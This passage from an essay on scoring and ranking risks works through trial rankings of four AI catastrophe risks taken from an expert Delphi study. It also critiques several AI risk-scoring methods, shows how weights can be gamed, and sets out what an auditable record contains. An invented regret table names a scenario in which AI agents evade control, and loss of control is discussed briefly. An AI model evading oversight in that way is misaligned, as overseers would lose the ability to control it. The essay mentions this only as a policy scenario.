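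The problem also exists outside Britain. *Politics and science in classifying the dangers of drugs* (Room and Lubman, 2010) cites a WHO expert committee's two proposals to loosen international controls on dronabinol, the main active ingredient of cannabis, as an example of the limits on what the political process will accept.

People still use the ranking as evidence. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* (2026) cites the ranking's scores for harm to users to argue that methamphetamine is much more serious than ordinary amphetamine, but warns that the scores are not a sentencing table.

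The published figures also let readers catch mistakes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that reducing the weight on any one of 11 criteria would move alcohol out of first place. This can't be right, because alcohol leads heroin by 17 points, and even removing a criterion couldn't close that gap when none has more than 11.6% of the weight. They probably meant increasing the weight. Readers can't check the reasons for keeping LSD in class A in the same way, because the government has published no scores or weights that would put it there.

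The ranking therefore made a disagreement between scientific advisers and ministers visible and fairly precise. A minister could have replied by disputing a score, choosing other weights, or explaining what the law is for besides reducing harm. Voters could then have judged the reply. But publishing the ranking did not oblige ministers to reply, whereas NICE's critics can appeal to a panel that has to answer them.

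## A trial ranking of AI risks

The Delphi study of AI risks has enough data to try out the additive model. Saeri and colleagues published experts' average estimates of the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, with and without practical mitigations. Suppose a government wants to know which of four risks should get extra money first.

| Risk | Chance without mitigation | Chance with mitigation | Fall in percentage points |
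|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Saeri and colleagues report three of the falls in whole points. The 7 for power centralization comes from subtraction.

The trial has two criteria. "Size" is the chance of catastrophe without mitigation, and "reduction" is the number of points that mitigation removes. On each criterion the highest figure gets 100, the lowest gets 0 and the others fall in proportion. Weapons and cyberattacks, for example, get 100 × (21.0 − 16.6) ÷ (21.5 − 16.6) = 90 for size. If size has weight w, then reduction has weight 1 − w, and the total is:

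V = w × size + (1 − w) × reduction

| Risk | Size | Reduction | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 90 | 67 | 69 | 78 | 87 |
| Power centralization | 29 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 26 |
| Competitive dynamics | 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 10 |

Dangerous capabilities rank first at every weight w between 0 and 1. Competitive dynamics rank second when w is below about 0.27, third up to about 0.78, and last above that.

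Dangerous capabilities are first or joint first on both criteria, so no choice of weights would rank another risk above them. A reader could see this from the original figures without a model. The model is more useful for competitive dynamics, because it shows how much their rank depends on a number that the experts never supplied.

### Choosing the weight

The size scale covers 4.9 percentage points and the reduction scale covers 3, so at equal weights one point of reduction counts as much as about 1.6 points of size.

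A government that believed the figures and cared only about preventing catastrophes would set w to 0, because the points that mitigation removes would be the whole benefit. Size deserves some weight only as a stand-in for benefits that the mitigation scenario leaves out, such as research that finds a new countermeasure. Size also overlaps with reduction, because the chance without mitigation includes the part that mitigation removes.

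At w = 0, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie, but only because of rounding. Subtracting the printed percentages gives falls of 9.5 points for dangerous capabilities, 9.0 for weapons, 7.0 for power centralization and 9.6 for competitive dynamics. With these figures, competitive dynamics lead when w is below about 0.04 and drop to third at about 0.20 instead of 0.27. Whether dangerous capabilities lead at every weight therefore depends on a tenth of a point. Anyone can remove the rounding by using the study's raw data, but a government shouldn't base its budget on a difference this small.

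### Changing the inputs

A ranking can stay the same under any weights and still be sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the experts had put weapons and cyberattacks at 22.0% instead of 21.0%, with the same 12% after mitigation, that risk would have ranked first on both size and reduction (10.0 points), and so would have led at every weight. A one-point change is small compared with the 95% interval for the original figure, which runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

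The intervals also allow a rough calculation of which of the four risks would be rated largest if Saeri and colleagues had surveyed every qualified expert. If each interval describes a bell curve and the four estimates are independent, dangerous capabilities have about a 47% chance of being rated largest, and weapons have about a 40% chance. The estimates aren't really independent, because many experts rated more than one risk. The odds account only for the luck of which experts took part, not for the possibility that the experts are wrong.

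The survey's instructions may also have raised the score for dangerous capabilities. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts were to use the highest severity level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. That favours broad categories such as dangerous capabilities, which can reach the top level in many ways. This may explain all of their half-point lead over weapons.

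### Headroom or tractability

Reduction may partly reflect a risk's starting level, not just its tractability, because risks that started high had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues add that mitigation may already be under way for some risks.

The proportional falls help a little to separate these explanations. Mitigation reduces the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and 39% for power centralization. The experts would have produced similar numbers if they had simply cut every estimate by two-fifths without picturing any particular measure. Mean severity also falls by similar amounts across all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

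Competitive dynamics are different, because mitigation removes 58% of their chance of catastrophe. The experts may have had specific measures in mind, such as rules that bind every developer and so weaken the race directly. If the government measures reduction as a share of the original risk, competitive dynamics rank first whenever w is below about 0.42. Percentage points are a better measure of harm avoided, but the share better indicates whether experts thought a risk was tractable. Both measures are reasonable, and switching between them changes which risk ranks first over much of the range of w, even when the weights stay the same.

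On the study's public page, MIT introduces five quotations as expert views on tractability, although according to the paper, the study did not address tractability. One expert predicts that cyberattacks will be a "permanent fixture" of AI risk. That may well be true, but a funder can't learn from it what another £10 million would achieve.

If mitigation would reduce a risk only slightly, that can be a reason for stronger action. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively mitigate might call for restricting deployment or pausing frontier development. In the additive model, such a risk loses points. A screening rule would instead set a limit on the risk that remains after mitigation. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. A government that used 10% as its limit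 would have to act on dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization, but not on competitive dynamics, which is at 7%.

Few of the results hold under all these changes. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are probably the two largest of the four risks, and the odds of either being larger are close to even. Power centralization scores below weapons on both criteria, so no weight can put it ahead, although there is about a one in four chance that a full survey would reverse their order on size alone. Mitigation probably reduces the risk from competitive dynamics by a larger proportion than it reduces the others. The rest depends on the value chosen for w, the choice between points and shares, the choice between adding and screening, and the decision to look at four of the 24 risks.

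### Proposals for scoring AI risks

Several researchers have proposed more ambitious ways to score AI risks. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks kinds of harm using past incidents. Experts made the 816 annotations it uses over four weeks in 2024. Each annotation records the kind of harm and the group that suffered it, such as users, workers or vulnerable people.

The analyst first puts the groups in order, from the one where harm is least severe to the one where it is most severe. For each kind of harm, the analyst then plots the cumulative share of incidents against the groups' places in that order. The area under the curve is the score, from 0 to 1. If straight lines join the points and there are M groups, the area is:

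score = (average place in the order − 0.5) ÷ M

The score is therefore a rescaled average rank. Suppose the general public ranks 1, workers 2 and vulnerable people 3. One kind of harm falls half on the public and half on vulnerable people, while another falls entirely on workers. Both have an average rank of 2, so both score (2 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5. But if harm to vulnerable people is ten times as bad as harm to workers, the scores should be far apart.

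Vei and colleagues use ranks because annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing how much worse. This is a sensible worry, but averaging the ranks assumes that every step between ranks is the same size, which they wanted to avoid assuming. The order of the groups is also a value judgement. It bases severity on the victim's group instead of the injury, so a worker who loses a hand counts the same as a worker who loses a day's pay.

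The score leaves out how often a harm occurs, because it uses only shares within each kind of harm. Human rights and civil liberties had the most annotations, including 40 that involved vulnerable groups, but political and physical harms ranked highest. Vei and colleagues report that their rankings stay stable when they reorder the groups or add errors to the annotations, which is reassuring about their data. But a danger with no incidents gets no score, so the method can't help rank the catastrophes in the Delphi study.

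*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that engineers use in nuclear power and spaceflight. They trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core, and calculate the chance of each from what they know about the parts. But AI models don't divide into parts with known failure rates, and they may fail in ways that nobody has listed.

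The adapted method therefore requires less precision. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and available actions for hazards. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, then place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They also record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Broad probability and severity bands can make it unclear which of two risks is larger. If the chance of an accident is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and it would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, the expected toll is between 10 and 1,000 deaths. A second accident that would kill the same number but is one band more likely has an expected toll of 100 to 10,000. The two ranges overlap, so the second accident could still be the smaller risk. Readers can't see this if the assessor reports only a "medium"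 and a "high" instead of the ranges. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that safety claims can fail when an unstated assumption is wrong, so the written assumptions may be more useful than the report card.

Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) come closer to the MCDA used in health care, but they rank AI models instead of risks. In their simulated scenarios, a medical institution chooses among ten diagnostic models by accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They apply five MCDA methods, each with four sets of weights. Health agencies and risk analysts could also compare several methods and sets of weights, because a top-ranked option that changes with the method needs more discussion. But a simulation can't show whether real hospitals would make better choices.

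### Scoring events that have never happened

The strongest objection to all these methods is that some AI risks have no reliable probabilities to put into them. Analysts call uncertainty deep when experts can't agree on the probabilities, how the system works, or even what could happen. A total of 78 for weapons looks as reliable as a total of 78 for car theft, although insurers have decades of records on car theft. On this view, scoring hides how little analysts know, and sensitivity analysis doesn't solve this because analysts can vary only the inputs they thought of.

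Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) give a more ordinary example in their OECD article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* Policymakers may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but cannot estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks across the economy will become. The article discusses a guide that advises governments to spend less effort on predicting probabilities and more on reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and staying able to adapt.

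People who favour scoring can reply that a government has to divide its budget anyway, so refusing to score loss of control only hides its place in the ranking. Régis and colleagues agree that uncertainty doesn't remove the need to decide. A government that focuses on resilience also has to set priorities, since it can't reduce every vulnerability at once. Deep uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on a single total, but it doesn't justify keeping the judgements private.

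Multicriteria mapping, which Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed in the 1990s, keeps the criteria and weights but does not produce a single total. Each participant chooses criteria, gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and sets weights. The analyst then reports the spread of rankings and who produced which, without averaging them. Stirling and a colleague used it to compare ways of growing oilseed rape, including genetically modified crops, where averaging would have hidden most of the disagreement.

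Suppose two officials map the four AI risks, one with w at 0.1 and the other with w at 0.9. The result would be:

| Risk | Range of places |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1st |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 2nd–3rd |
| Power centralization | 3rd–4th |
| Competitive dynamics | 2nd–4th |

This shows more of the disagreement than an average, which would put competitive dynamics third without showing that one official ranks them last. But mapping can also leave the ranking too uncertain to help a minister who has to make a decision. If the officials use the ends of the 95% intervals as their optimistic and pessimistic scores for size, any of the four risks could come first or last on that criterion.

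Another approach is to compare measures instead of risks and choose one that does reasonably well in every plausible future. The figures in this invented example are the benefit of each measure on a common scale.

| Measure | Cyberattacks surge | AI agents evade control | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block hacking requests to AI models | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Monitor AI agents | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Manual backups for hospitals and power grids | 60 | 60 | 20 |

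A planner's regret is how much worse the chosen measure performs than the best measure for the future that occurs. If the planner blocks hacking requests and agents then evade control, the regret is 80 − 10 = 70. Monitoring agents also has a maximum regret of 70, reached if cyberattacks surge. The maximum for backups is 30, so a planner who wants to keep the maximum regret low picks backups, even though they are not the best measure in either emergency.

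The planner didn't need to know how likely each future was, but the benefits are still estimates, and somebody has to choose which futures to include. All three measures might do poorly in a fourth future, in which an AI-designed virus spreads. This approach also tends to favour general preparations over specific ones, which is a mistake if one danger is much more likely than the rest.

There are enough records of fraud and ordinary cyberattacks to give these risks scores with ranges. For loss of control, a government would do better to compare measures across several scenarios and publish the spread of expert opinion without a total score.

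### When people score their own risks

Scoring can also go wrong because the people doing it want a particular answer. For instance, the obvious remedies for competitive dynamics are rules for developers, so a trade body for AI companies might want that risk ranked low. If it set the weights in the trial, it could put competitive dynamics last by choosing w = 0.8, without changing any other figure, and defend the choice as a focus on the biggest dangers.

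Scores offer more opportunities to skew a ranking than weights do, because there are more of them. Murphy and Matthews (2026) note in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that a team that rates its own system as risky may face a delay or have to pay for more controls. They want companies to replace impressions with 64 checkable factors. To estimate how likely a bias incident is, a team would record whether anyone has tested for bias, how often incidents have happened before and how diverse the affected population is.

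This is a real improvement, since an auditor can ask to see the test results. The formula they suggest is easier to abuse:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Each input runs from 1 to 5. A risk with the highest likelihood and the highest impact scores 25 × 0.2 = 5 if the team rates its own controls at 4. A much milder risk, with likelihood 2, impact 3 and controls rated 1, scores almost as much, at 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the team rates its controls at 5, every risk scores zero. Even the lowest rating for controls reduces the score by a fifth.

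A team can also argue about which factors apply. Under Murphy and Matthews' rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. For example, exposure of sensitive data gets an impact of at least 4 if the system has many users and holds very sensitive, very valuable data. If the team persuades itself that a pilot doesn't have "many" users, an impact of 4 drops to 3 and the whole score falls by a quarter. Murphy and Matthews present the rule as a guideline and acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real organisations.

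One remedy is to publish the score before controls beside the score after them. A reader who saw 25 next to 0 would know which number to question. Another is to divide the work, much as NICE does, and have people with no stake in the result set the weights. The company still has to be involved, because it usually knows the system best.

Some gaming happens before anyone enters a score. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage determines which impacts get emphasis, which stakeholders take part and how much risk is acceptable. An organisation can leave manipulation out of its criteria instead of giving it a low score. Fixing the criteria, scales and measures before seeing any scores makes gaming harder. In the trial, it would have stopped an analyst from trying both points and shares and reporting whichever produced the better headline.

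Research groups, like companies, can have an interest in the result. A group that studies the risk of biological weapons gains if that risk ranks first, and may sincerely believe that it should. The same precautions work whether the bias would raise a risk's rank or lower it.

### What an auditable record contains

An outsider needs more than the final table to check a ranking. A short record of the trial would look like this.

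| Entry | For the trial |
|---|---|
| Decision | which of four AI risks should get extra money first |
| Options considered and rejected | 20 of the study's 24 risks left out to keep the example small, including environmental harm, which stays at 12% with mitigation |
| Criteria, and when somebody fixed them | size and reduction, chosen after the survey results were public |
| Evidence for each score | average estimates from panels of 68 to 120 experts, with intervals for size |
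| Who set the weights | nobody, so the results cover every weight |
| Sensitivity results | a one-point rise for weapons puts them first, and measuring reduction by share favours competitive dynamics |
| Overrides, with reasons | none |
| Dissent | experts disagreed sharply about how much chance to give to catastrophe |
| Review date | the next survey, or sooner after a major incident |

The record shows two weaknesses in the trial. The criteria were chosen after the data, and the reason for leaving out 20 risks wouldn't satisfy anyone who works on one of them. A real agency would have to choose its criteria first and give a better reason for any risks it left out.

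Some entries need more detail than organisations usually give. The evidence for a score should include its source and date and how confident the scorer was, so that readers can tell a count of incidents from a guess. Dissenters should record their own scores and weights as well as their objections. Readers can then calculate the dissenters' rankings, and may find that even a heated disagreement did not change the order.

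If officials override the calculated ranking, they should keep the original result and record their reason beside it. If they give the same reason three years running, it should probably become a criterion.

An annual review alone would miss most of what happens in AI in a year. Officials should also rescore the affected risks within weeks of a serious incident or of a new model crossing a danger threshold. They may also need to add a criterion between reviews. They should then rerun the old ranking with the new criterion, as WHO could have done when it changed its criteria for bacteria.

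The work is manageable. Suppose an agency scores 20 risks on five criteria, which makes 100 scores.

| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Evidence and a written reason for each score, at half a day each | 50 |
| A two-day workshop for 12 people | 24 |
| Setting the criteria, sensitivity analysis and writing up | 16 |
| **Total** | **90** |

At £700 a day, this comes to £63,000. The figures are rough guesses, but even three times that amount would be under 2% of a £10 million programme. Updates should cost less because many scores will carry over. A small company with five serious risks and three criteria could probably finish in a couple of weeks. Most organisations will worry more about embarrassment than staff time, because a written reason is easy to quote after something goes wrong.

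Secret evidence is a harder problem. The British register withholds some scores for security reasons, and a company can't publish the details of a flaw it hasn't fixed. But the criteria, the weights and the names of the people who set them are rarely secret. The agency can publish those, mark each score that relies on secret evidence, and give the full record to a reviewer with security clearance. The reviewer would report publicly on whether officials followed the method and whether the evidence supports the scores.

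The agency can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full record on the day it adopts the ranking. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the secrecy ends, perhaps ten years later, outsiders can use it to confirm that they are reading the original reasons.

Readers can also work out how much a secret score could affect the ranking. Suppose the evidence on reducing weapons risks were secret, so the public couldn't see that weapons scored 67 for reduction. At w = 0.5, the total for weapons would be 45 if the hidden score were 0 and 95 if it were 100. Dangerous capabilities total 100 and competitive dynamics total 50, so weapons must come second or third whatever the hidden score is. This works only when few scores are hidden. If officials withhold half the table, almost any order becomes possible, and the public has to rely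 on the reviewer.
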